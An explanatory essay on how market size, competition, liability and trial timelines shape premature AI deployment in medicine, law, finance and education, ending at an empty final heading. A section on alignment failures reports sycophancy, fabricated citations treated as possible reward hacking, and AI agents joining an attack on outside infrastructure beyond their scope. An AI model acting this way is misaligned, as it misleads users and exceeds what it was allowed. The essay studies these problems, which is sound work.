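# How market size shapes which domains get premature AI deployment

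## What makes an AI deployment premature?

An AI deployment is premature when a system comes into wide use before there is good enough evidence that it is safe and useful for the work it does. Medicine has faced the same problem with drugs for decades, and most countries require companies to run trials before selling them. Most AI products face no such requirement. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hospitals, law firms, banks and schools have adopted language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, alongside older kinds of AI that read scans or score loan applications.

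One theory is that money explains where premature deployment happens first. Sellers build for the customers who will pay the most, and some of those customers work in fields where a mistake can kill someone or ruin their livelihood. AI may therefore reach those fields before there is evidence that it works. Testing this theory requires defining "market", "adoption" and "evidence", because each can mean several things.

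### Market size and uptake

Market size means the revenue that sellers can expect from a product, which is far less than what a whole sector spends. Discussions of AI often confuse the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, observes that pay for labour makes up over half of world GDP and concludes that the incentive to automate is extraordinarily large. That may be right for AI as a whole, but a company that sells note-taking software to doctors earns only licence fees, not doctors' salaries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country spends 100 billion a year on doctors, notes take up a tenth of their time, the software saves a tenth of that, and competition leaves the sellers a fifth of the saving. Their market is then 200 million a year, or 0.2% of the spending.

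Uptake is the share of firms, workers or cases in which an AI system is used, and the figure depends heavily on which of the three is counted. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of software that records a patient's visit and drafts the doctor's note. Two groups of doctors each received a different tool, which one group used in 33.5% of visits and the other in 29.5%. Uptake was therefore 100% when measured by doctors with access and about a third when measured by visits.

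Neither figure shows whether anything dangerous depended on the AI. When most lawyers in a survey report using AI, for example, they may mostly be using it for emails. A draft note that a doctor can reread before signing is less risky than a diagnosis nobody checks. The relevant measure for prematurity is uptake in high-stakes tasks, meaning the share of scans read, briefs filed, loans refused or exams marked in which an AI system shaped the result. Such figures are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that adoption data are scarce even for whole occupations, particularly outside the United States.

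### Five levels of evidence

Radiologists have long ranked the evidence for their tools. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos et al., 2025) uses a six-level scale, adapted from a 1991 scheme, that starts at technical feasibility and ends at costs to society. A simpler five-level scale applies more easily to law, finance and education.

Some vendors claim that their AI product works but offer no evidence an outsider can check. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* searched the published literature on AI products for eye images and found no evidence for one of them, DeepDee. Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed paper for 34% of the 173 radiology products they examined, all certified for sale in the European Union by March 2023. EU law requires makers to hold clinical evidence, but the public cannot see it.

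**Accuracy on past data.** Developers test the system on old cases that have known answers and were kept out of its training. OphtAI, another product in the eye review, had reached only this level. According to *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for testing clinical AI, a single overall score from such tests is still the main evidence before deployment, and it can hide poor results in a subgroup of patients or a heavy dependence on the choice of alarm threshold.

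Studies of performance in live use record what happens when workers use the system on real cases, without a randomly chosen comparison group. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* did this for a scribe tool in one medical group. Most of the doctors reported that it saved them hours a week outside clinic time. Computer logs showed 13.6 fewer minutes a day spent on notes, but they covered only the 45 heavy users out of 79, so the average for everyone was probably lower.

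In a **controlled trial on a process measure**, researchers assign the tool at random and compare the groups on something easy to record, such as minutes saved, that stands in for the outcome people care about. The trial of two AI scribes, which randomised 238 doctors in 14 specialties, belongs at this level. One tool cut time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group; the other made no significant difference. The doctors also reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", so a tool could in principle make notes quicker but worse. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the researchers want longer studies to measure the quality, cost and experience of care.

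The best-known AI example of a controlled trial on the outcome that matters is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which software sorted mammograms into those that one radiologist should read and those that needed two. The trial measured the rate of interval cancers, which The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that among roughly 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with the usual two readers. The uncertainty range for the AI group's rate, 1.23 to 1.92, includes the other group's rate. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse (its designers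 had set the limit at 20%), but it does not show that it was better. A stricter test would also compare deaths, which take many more years to count.

An AI tool that scores well on past cases may not bring a benefit once doctors, habits and workflow come into play. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* draws this lesson from the PROTEUS trial, which tested AI help in reading heart scans to decide which patients needed an invasive test. The trial, run in twenty British centres, could not show that decisions with AI were at least as good as decisions without it. Few tools reach this kind of trial. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a count of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 2.4% were randomised trials.

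An entry requirement, the proof that the law or a buyer demands before anyone may use a product, can be low on the scale, so lawful sale does not imply a high level either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the main American route for AI medical devices requires a maker to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. The route does not require a forward-looking test of whether the device works in the clinic.

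### Stakes, reversibility and the case for going early

An AI deployment is premature when a system is widely used with too little evidence, given the harm it could cause and how hard that harm would be to undo. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* holds that an autonomous system that decides which patients can skip a molecular test needs much more evidence than a measuring aid whose output a pathologist reviews. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, accepts data from routine care in place of formal trials when the risk is low.

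Undoing a deployment can be harder than it looks. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, after its release. They also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A hospital that then switches off the tool is left with doctors who are worse at detecting tumours than they were before it arrived.

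Calling a deployment premature is also a judgement about the decision at the time it was made, so a tool that turns out well may still have been deployed too early.

Early use is not always premature. In a hypothetical example, a tool has a 70% chance of benefiting the people it affects by 10 units a year and a 30% chance of harming them by 15 units a year. The tool will be available for five years, and at the start nobody can tell whether it is good or harmful. The expected value of using it without knowing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 units a year.

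| Policy | Calculation | Value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Use it and never learn which kind it is | 5 × 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Wait a year for a decisive trial, then use it only if good | 4 × 0.7 × 10 | 28 |
| Use it at once, learn within a year, stop if harmful | 2.5 + 28 | 30.5 |
| The same, but stopping fails half the time | 30.5 − 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 × 15 | 21.5 |

Immediate use with learning beats waiting by 2.5, the value of the first year. That advantage depends on people discovering the harm within a year and managing to stop. If the chance that they do both is *s*, immediate use is worth 12.5 + 18*s*, and it beats waiting only when *s* is above about 86%. If daily use never reveals the harm, *s* is zero and immediate use is worth no more than it would be without monitoring.

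Greater potential harm also favors waiting. If a harmful tool would do more than about 23 a year in harm, instead of 15, the first year of deployment has a negative expected value, and waiting is better even if stopping always works. But trials are often slow. If the decisive one takes two years, waiting is worth only 21, slightly less than going ahead with a stop button that fails half the time. The example leaves out the cost of the trial and the chance that it settles nothing, both of which count against waiting. It also adds up everybody's gains and losses, which no single firm does. Separate economic models cover how firms choose under this sort of uncertainty.

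### Alignment failures and ordinary errors

An AI tool can cause harm through an ordinary error, in which it pursues the intended goal but fails, or through an alignment failure, in which it competently pursues something its users or makers did not intend. Google DeepMind's paper illustrates ordinary error with an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Its example of alignment failure is sycophancy. In one experiment, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion of it 80% of the time. The model recognized the user's opinion, but it had probably learned to agree because human raters gave higher marks to agreeable answers during training.

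The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More capable systems should make fewer mistakes, as the DeepMind paper predicts, but they can also fit their answers more closely to the user's wishes. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction between harms from competence and harms from incompetence, and warns that fixing the second can worsen the first.

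Researchers disagree on exactly where to draw the line. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects rival definitions, some about a system's goals and others about its behaviour. The DeepMind paper's broad definition covers any harm caused by a factor inside the system or its training that the designers would not endorse, including harm from a loan model biased against a minority. Under the narrower definition above, a loan model that is merely less accurate for that minority is making ordinary errors.

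Whichever definition one prefers, a bad result does not prove an alignment failure. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that almost any harm can pass for "unintended" if people work out the intention afterwards. He recommends judging an act by what people could have known at the time, as negligence law does. One incident he describes clearly counts as a failure by that test, because AI agents joined an attack on outside infrastructure after one of them had written that it was "outside intended scope".

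Invented citations, such as a court case or journal article that does not exist, are much harder to classify. The argument that they are ordinary errors starts from statistics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model will get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to invent at least 20% of birthdays. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) adds that the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. If those states don't distinguish a real case from an invented one, the model can hardly be preferring the invented one.

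The same paper by Kalai and colleagues also makes the opposing argument. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) goes further and treats the behaviour as a stable product of training rather than an error. On this view, invented citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

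Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of openly available models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, which had only their initial training on text. Others had gone through post-training, in which developers tune a model toward answers people prefer. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the tuned models but not in the base models, a gap of 47.8 percentage points. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, scored the tuned models' output higher 86% of the time because it contained more citations.

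That looks bad for the ordinary-error account, but Naboulsi's own answer is "possibly, but not proven". The rise was not steepest where invention was most tempting, as he had predicted. The tuned models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. They were also fairly small, so their rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. A proper test would change the reward during training and check whether the invention changes with it. Until someone runs one, it is sensible to treat a particular wrong citation as an ordinary error, and the habit of offering one when the system has nothing to offer as a probable alignment failure.

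### Four facts about each sector

We can compare medicine, law, finance and education by the size of the market for AI, how widely AI is used, the best evidence for it, and who bears the consequences when it is wrong.

The first three measures need some caution. Where only a sector's total spending is known, it gives an upper limit on market size. Uptake should refer to use in high-stakes tasks wherever that has been counted. "Best evidence" is a generous measure because it rates a whole sector by its strongest product. Even within radiology, Antonissen and colleagues found that brain imaging had the most products, most of them with low-level evidence or none, while chest imaging had the most products with higher-level evidence.

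Private damage is the part of a harm that falls on the firm using the AI, such as compensation, fines and lost customers. Social damage is the total harm to everyone. When a hospital's software misses a tumour, the patient bears most of the loss, and the hospital bears some of it only if the patient finds out and sues. This gap considerably changes the result of the earlier example. If the firm there bore only 5 of the 15 in harm that a bad tool causes each year, and kept all the gains from a good one, it would get 27.5 from using the tool for five years without ever learning which kind it had. That is almost exactly what it would get by waiting for the trial.

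## Why would a larger market bring AI out before its evidence is ready?

The firm in the last example gained almost as much from using an untested tool as from waiting a year for a trial, so a little competition could be enough to lead it not to wait. The argument is that larger markets attract more sellers, sellers with more rivals release their products sooner, and hurried sellers leave out the evidence that takes longest to collect. Most of the data on these claims come from drugs and laboratory biology, where economists can measure both the size of the reward and the quality of the work.

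### Do larger markets draw more products?

It is hard to show that large markets cause innovation, because good products also create large markets. Heart drugs, for example, may earn a lot partly because somebody invented good ones. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using demographic change, which drug companies did not cause. As the American baby-boom generation aged, demand fell for drugs that young people take and rose for drugs that middle-aged people take.

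Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and measured how much each age group spent on each category in the late 1990s. They then calculated how the market for each category would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if that spending pattern had stayed fixed and only the incomes of the age groups had changed. They compared this measure, which they called potential market size, with the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved.

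When potential market size rose by 1%, the total number of new drugs rose by 6%. Much of that increase came from generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The rise was about 4% for non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. Acemoglu and Linn estimate that a 1% rise in potential market size goes with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to sales. Their theoretical model predicts this, because the profit from owning the best drug in a category is proportional to what people spend on that category, and firms keep investing in research until the profit no longer justifies the cost.

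Later work found a much weaker response. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used worldwide sales from 1997 to 2007 and counted new drugs launched anywhere. They isolated the part of sales that came from national income and from deaths due to the diseases each class of drug treats, since a newly launched drug was unlikely to have changed either so quickly. They estimated an elasticity of 0.23, so 10% more revenue brings only 2.3% more new drugs. On average, it took an extra $2.5 billion of revenue to support one more drug. They suggest that the response is weak because each new entrant drives down prices for the rest, companies have already made the easiest discoveries, and regulatory approval has become more expensive.

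After the conversion to actual sales, the two elasticity estimates still differ widely, at about 1 and 0.23. If they hold over such a wide range, a market ten times larger would attract about ten times as many new drugs under the first estimate and about 1.7 times as many under the second. The lower figure seems the safer guide because it rests on measured revenue instead of a conversion, and because Dubois and colleagues report that most earlier estimates for new drugs were also well below 1, at around 0.5.

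A larger market also seems to encourage product development more than basic research. Medicare Part D, a programme that subsidises prescription drugs for elderly and disabled Americans, suddenly enlarged the market for those drugs. According to Dubois and colleagues, another team found that early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8% for every 1% increase in the market. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no effect on biomedical research in the decade after the programme began, apart from limited signs of a response among company scientists doing applied work. If AI follows the same pattern, a large market will attract companies that adapt existing models to medicine or law much more than it attracts research into how those models fail.

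Drug trials respond more to market size than approved drugs do, although the two estimates use different data and their ratio is only rough. Dubois and colleagues plausibly suggest that a larger market may prompt many more attempts, a smaller share of which succeed. Drug regulators keep the failures off the market. Where an AI product faces no entry requirement, failed attempts can go on sale too, so the number of AI products may respond to market size more like the number of drug trials than the number of approved drugs.

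### Do more rivals bring earlier releases?

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit, and teams usually cannot see how far their rivals have got. A team that works longer produces a more accurate shape but runs a greater risk that a rival publishes first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models this choice. In the model, teams put more effort into trying to start work on important proteins. Each team is then more likely to have a rival, so it stops sooner. The most important proteins should therefore get the most hurried work.

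A simple case in which the winner takes everything shows how this works. Suppose that the quality of a product after *m* years of work is 1 − e^(−*km*). Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and *k* sets the speed. Rivals arrive at a rate of *h* a year, so the chance that nobody has arrived after *m* years is e^(−*hm*). The firm discounts future income at a rate of *r* a year. If a perfect product would earn *V*, the expected value of releasing after *m* years is:

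*V* × (1 − e^(−*km*)) × e^(−(*h*+*r*)*m*)

The firm should keep working while quality is growing, in proportional terms, faster than *h* + *r*, and release the product when the two are equal. At that point e^(−*km*) equals (*h* + *r*)/(*k* + *h* + *r*), which gives:

quality at release = *k* / (*k* + *h* + *r*)

The prize, *V*, cancels out because doubling it doubles both the value of releasing today and the value of releasing next year, so a larger prize doesn't change which is better. Similarly, in Hill and Stein's full model, a protein's importance affects when a team stops work only by making a rival more likely. In this simple case, a larger market brings earlier release only by attracting rivals.

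The table uses a *k* of 1 and an *r* of 0.05. It is based on the assumptions that rivals arrive at a rate proportional to their number and that a small market has an arrival rate of 0.2.

| Market | Rivals' arrival rate a year | Quality at release | Months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 0 | 0.95 | 37 |
| Small market | 0.2 | 0.80 | 19 |
| Ten times larger, elasticity of 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 15 |
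| Five times as many rivals as the small market | 1 | 0.49 | 8 |
| Ten times larger, elasticity of 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 5 |

The effect of market size therefore depends heavily on the disputed elasticity. Under the estimate by Dubois and colleagues, a tenfold larger market shortens the work by only four months and lowers quality by only a tenth. Under Acemoglu and Linn's estimate, it lowers quality by more than half.

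The prize cancels out only because the example assumes that further development costs nothing. Suppose development costs *c* a year until the firm either releases its product or loses to a rival. Quality at release becomes (*k* − *c*/*V*)/(*k* + *h* + *r*), so a larger prize now justifies more development. If the annual cost is a fifth of the prize in the small market, quality there is 0.64. In a market ten times larger, it is 0.71 with the weaker response from rivals and 0.32 with the stronger one. A larger market can therefore lead to better products if it offers much more money but attracts few competitors.

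The example also exaggerates the pressure in markets where the runner-up earns something. Hill and Stein let the second team keep part of the credit, and in their model the rush weakens as that share grows and disappears if both teams get equal credit. Much of the AI market looks closer to equal rewards than to a race with one winner. For instance, the radiology products that Antonissen and colleagues examined all held certification for sale in Europe at the same time.

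Hill and Stein tested their predictions on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive calculates or checks the scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores. To measure a protein's importance, Hill and Stein used facts available beforehand, such as the species it came from, to predict how many citations its structure would get. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

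Teams were over 60% more likely to race each other on the important proteins, though races were still uncommon, at about one protein in ten. Scientists finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of the proteins, in case important ones are simply harder to work on. This reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. A better check comes from structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. They publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. They spent more time on important proteins. The quality of their work still fell as importance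 rose, but the decline was only about 40% as steep as other scientists'. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a conservative estimate, since the publicly funded teams may care a little about priority too.

They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those asked to imagine a project that another team was almost certainly pursuing said they would submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined a project with no likely rival. The threat of a rival also shortened the planned time in every other field surveyed, among thousands of scientists in fields from ecology to optics. It had a much smaller effect on the checks they planned to run. Among the structural biologists, an index of six checks fell by 3.4%, while plans to repeat the key experiments and run additional ones fell by 5 to 10%.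 These are stated intentions, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

Adding rivals does not speed up AI development in every model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each laboratory races harder as others join if the total danger, at a given level of research, does not depend on how many there are. If each laboratory instead brings a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In the paper's main figures, three racing laboratories complete in 18 months a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common limit. Those figures illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of its size, because Gan assumed the racing speed and then chose the strength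 of competition to match.

### Which evidence gets left out?

A firm may know within months that its product runs smoothly but need years to show that it helps anyone. In the example above, a finished product that waits another *T* years for a trial keeps only e^(−(*h*+*r*)*T*) of its expected value, because a rival may arrive in the meantime. The trial is worth running only if the proof raises what buyers will pay by enough to offset this loss.

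With an arrival rate of 0.2, a two-year trial on the outcome that matters would have to raise the product's value by 65% to be worth running, while a three-month trial on a process measure would have to raise it by only 6%. With an arrival rate of 1, the short trial would have to raise the value by 30%, and the long one would have to multiply it by eight. A firm under heavy pressure might still run the short trial but would almost certainly skip the long one if it could.

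Drug companies cannot skip the evidence, but cancer research suggests they favor trials that finish sooner. Regulators usually want proof that a cancer drug prolongs life, which takes longer to collect when patients live longer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not.

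Budish and colleagues saw the same pattern across all the cancer trials they could find from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread, which about 10% of patients survive for five years, and just over 6,000 were for localised cancers, which about 70% survive for that long. Fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. They roughly adjusted for market size by dividing the number of trials by the years of life each group loses to cancer. This barely changed the pattern, which suggests that the time needed to collect evidence has an effect separate from that of market size.

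Companies may avoid slow trials for two reasons. A patent usually runs for 20 years from about the time of the invention, so a long trial uses up years in which the company could have sold the drug without competition. Managers may also care too much about the near future. The data cannot show which reason matters more.

For some cancers, the regulator accepts a process measure (a "surrogate endpoint" in medicine) in place of survival. Budish and colleagues found no tendency for companies to neglect patients who live longer with those cancers. This suggests that long trials, and not just a shortage of promising drug ideas for early cancers, explain the neglect elsewhere. They also found that long trials deter private funders more than public ones. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer had either relied on process measures or come through publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues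 estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

If the law requires slow evidence, companies may leave a useful product undeveloped, but if it doesn't, they can develop the product without the evidence. Two fields with equally large markets and equally slow evidence could therefore end up with opposite problems, one short of products and the other full of untested ones, because only one has an entry requirement. Both outcomes do some harm. The 890,000 lost years resulted from requiring proof, or at least from requiring it without paying for it.

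In drug development, process measures can lead to treatments that would otherwise never exist, which is why Budish and colleagues consider using them more widely. But a company selling AI without an entry requirement can choose its own process measure, and it has a strong incentive to pick one that is quick to record and likely to show a good result, such as minutes saved on notes.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on how people weigh speed against safety in a race. Pairs of volunteers played a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move forward one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10,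 60 or 90% depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were almost twice as high in the round after an opponent had chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, but this result was less certain because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another.

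The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The game always had two players, so it cannot show whether more rivals would have led to more risk. It may also understate the temptation to act unsafely in real markets, because players bore the whole risk of their own unsafe choices, while a company selling AI often bears only part of the damage. If players really were responding to their opponents' choices, though, one early release could set off others even in a market with few sellers.

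### How far can drugs and proteins stand in for AI?

Entering the AI market is usually much cheaper than developing a drug. A company that builds a legal or medical product on somebody else's language model needs far less than $2.5 billion in revenue to justify the effort, so a market of a given size has room for many more sellers. This is a reason to expect more rivals in AI than the drug figures imply. But an AI company loses less if a rival gets to market first, because AI companies can sell similar products side by side, whereas patents often give one drug company a market to itself for years.

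Hill and Stein note that their results should carry over only to fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, where coming second is costly, and where quality comes from steady effort. AI meets the first condition fairly well, since anyone can see that hospitals and banks have money to spend. It meets the third only partly, because much of an AI product's quality comes from the underlying model. When another company improves that model, every seller who uses it gets the improvement at about the same time, so waiting makes a firm's product better without putting it ahead of competitors.

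Buyers can also see the quality of a protein structure, because the archive publishes the scores, but they often cannot see the quality of an AI product. The simple example assumed that buyers pay in proportion to quality. If instead only half of the price depends on quality, quality at release falls from 0.80 to 0.60 with an arrival rate of 0.2. With an arrival rate of 1, the firm does best to release at once, however bad the product is. Releasing a bad product would ruin the firm if customers found out and left or sued, and fear of this can make it wait.

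The largest difference is probably that companies can update software after they sell it, whereas improving a rushed protein structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on redoing structures that racing had spoiled, although the new versions closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality. They contrast this with a survey of bird proteins from the 1960s. If its compiler had rushed out half of it, other scientists could have added the missing species without repeating any work. An AI product is more like the bird survey, since its maker can release a weak version and improve it later.

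Evidence about an AI product, like a protein crystal, is hard to fix afterward. Results from a trial of one version may not hold for the next, and a trial that goes wrong has to start again with new people. Hill and Stein cite AstraZeneca's trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, which gave some volunteers half a dose by mistake, probably because of time pressure. Correcting the study would have meant recruiting new volunteers. Racing may therefore do less lasting damage to AI products than to protein structures, but more to the evidence on whether the products work.

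## When does a firm's own interest make it wait?

A company that releases a bad product may lose customers, pay damages or face fines, and a company with more customers has more to lose. A larger market could therefore make companies more careful. Economic theory supports this up to a point, but the argument is much weaker when other people bear most of the harm.

### Do larger markets make products safer?

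Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an industry in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a customer service chatbot that might give unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Each agency can make such accidents rarer by buying more safety training data, and the provider can do the same for the underlying model.

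Tsoy assumes that accidents follow a scaling law, a regular pattern in which a model's errors fall as its training data grow. With *n* data points, the chance of an accident in each use is proportional to 1/*n*^*β*, where *β* describes how easily the model learns. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves the chance of an accident in each use.

A simplified version shows how much data a firm will buy. Suppose it has *M* customers, accidents cost it *b*/*n*^*β* per customer, and each data point costs *c*. Its total cost is:

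*bM*/*n*^*β* + *cn*

The firm should keep buying until the next data point saves no more in accidents than it costs. The saving is *βbM*/*n*^(*β*+1), and setting it equal to *c* gives:

*n* = (*βbM*/*c*)^(1/(1+*β*))

Safety data therefore grows with market size as *M*^(1/(1+*β*)), as it does in Tsoy's full model. Errors per use fall as *M*^(−*β*/(1+*β*)). Total accidents, which are errors per use multiplied by the number of uses, rise as *M*^(1/(1+*β*)). If *β* is 1, a market 100 times larger has ten times the safety data, a tenth of the error rate and ten times the accidents.

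So each customer is safer in the larger market, but more people are harmed. The accident total could also rise by more than ten times, because Tsoy allows for some accidents that no amount of data would prevent, and those grow in proportion to use. (Tsoy's *M* is a number of customers, but revenue grows at the same rate if each customer pays the same.)

The cost of an accident to the firm, *b*, affects how much safety data it buys in the same way as the number of customers. If accidents in hospitals cost a firm 100 times as much as accidents in travel agencies, it will buy ten times as much safety data for hospitals. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect more careful products in high-stakes work, but it depends on what accidents cost the firm, not on how much they harm patients.

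Competition also encourages spending on safety in this model, because a safer product costs less to run and so takes customers from rivals. Under Tsoy's formulas, five firms whose products rate 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 each end up with about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. Hill and Stein found that competition made biologists hurry and do worse work, but those biologists lost credit by finishing late. In Tsoy's model, the firms all sell at the same time and choose only how much to spend, so it cannot show whether competition's effect on spending outweighs its effect on release dates.

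A larger market may also attract more firms, leaving each with a smaller share of the customers who make safety data worth buying. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a market that starts with five firms, with a *β* of 1 and the same similarity of 0.5. It assumes that the firms' own data determine how safe the products are.

| Market | Firms | Errors per use | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
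| Small market | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times larger, no new firms | 5 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 100 times larger, elasticity of 0.23 | 14 | 0.14 | 19 |
| 100 times larger, elasticity of 1 | 500 | 0.74 | 118 |

If the number of firms responds to market size as weakly as Dubois and colleagues found for drugs, most of the safety gain remains. If the number of firms grows as fast as the market, nearly all of the gain disappears, and accidents rise slightly faster than market size because competition lowers prices, which increases use.

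### Why might the model's provider spend too little?

Having the provider buy safety data would often be cheaper than having each firm buy its own, because the provider's data improve every product built on the model. But the provider earns only the fees it negotiates with each firm, and these give it only part of the benefit.

While firms are still buying their own data, extra data from the provider do not make the final products safer, because the firms buy less of their own. This saves them money, and the provider recovers a share of the saving through its fees. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a fixed subscription, and its data are less relevant to each firm's work, so that 100 of its data points are worth ten of the firm's own. The provider will then buy a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain collectively by paying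 it to buy more, but each negotiates separately and hopes to benefit from what the others pay for.

Market size does not affect the provider's spending in this case. The firms save the price of the data they no longer need to buy, and that price does not depend on how many customers they have.

If the provider serves enough firms, it may buy so much data that the firms buy none. Its spending then does rise with market size, but the effect on safety is weaker. With the same assumptions about relevance and a *β* of 1, a market 100 times larger has about a fifth of the error rate, rather than a tenth, and about 22 times the accidents. Tsoy also considers firms that build on an open-weight model whose maker collects no fees. These firms must pay for all the extra safety data themselves, so their products are generally less safe.

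### How strong a brake are liability and reputation?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents raise *b* and lead firms to buy more safety data, though they also reduce profits and may slow adoption. It makes no difference whether the law holds the provider or the firms responsible for a given cost, because a provider that has to pay raises its fees enough to recover the money.

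It does matter if nobody in the industry pays for the harm. Suppose a firm bears only a hundredth of the cost of its accidents. Because the formula above multiplies *b* by *M*, a market 100 times larger would only bring the error rate back to that of the small market with full liability, and there would be 100 times as many accidents as in that small market. If the firm bears a third of the cost, as in the earlier example where it paid 5 of the 15 in harm, its error rate is about 1.7 times what it would be under full liability.

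Reputation can encourage care even without lawsuits, but only if customers learn about accidents and know which product caused them. A travel agency's customer will probably notice bad advice about a refund, but someone denied a bank loan because of a faulty score may never find out the score was wrong.

Neither brake works well against a catastrophe. Tsoy's model deliberately leaves catastrophes out and covers frequent, smaller errors that more data can steadily reduce. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so very large harms barely affect its calculations. For example, if a company worth $100 million has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm to society is $10 million, but the company's expected loss is $100,000.

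There is some evidence that liability can lead companies either to improve a product or to abandon it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. This drop does not show that the remaining implants were safer, and some of the lost ones might have helped patients. The paper also cites research finding that concern about harm from radiation devices led the industry to develop safer technology.

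Even full liability may not stop a company that underestimates the danger. Suppose a tool brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is unsafe, also does harm of 3. A regulator puts the chance of harm at 35%, so it expects a net loss of 0.05. The developer puts the chance at 10%, so it expects a net gain of 0.7 even if it must pay for all the harm, and it releases the tool.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on harm generally fail to produce the best outcome in this situation. A charge of more than 10 for harm of 3 would deter the developer in the example, but the regulator cannot see what the developer believes, so it does not know what to charge. The paper links such disagreement and uncertainty to major insurers' recent attempts to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. A company without cover would have to pay for its own mistakes,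 which might make it more careful, but its victims would be less likely to receive full compensation.

### What if other people bear the harm?

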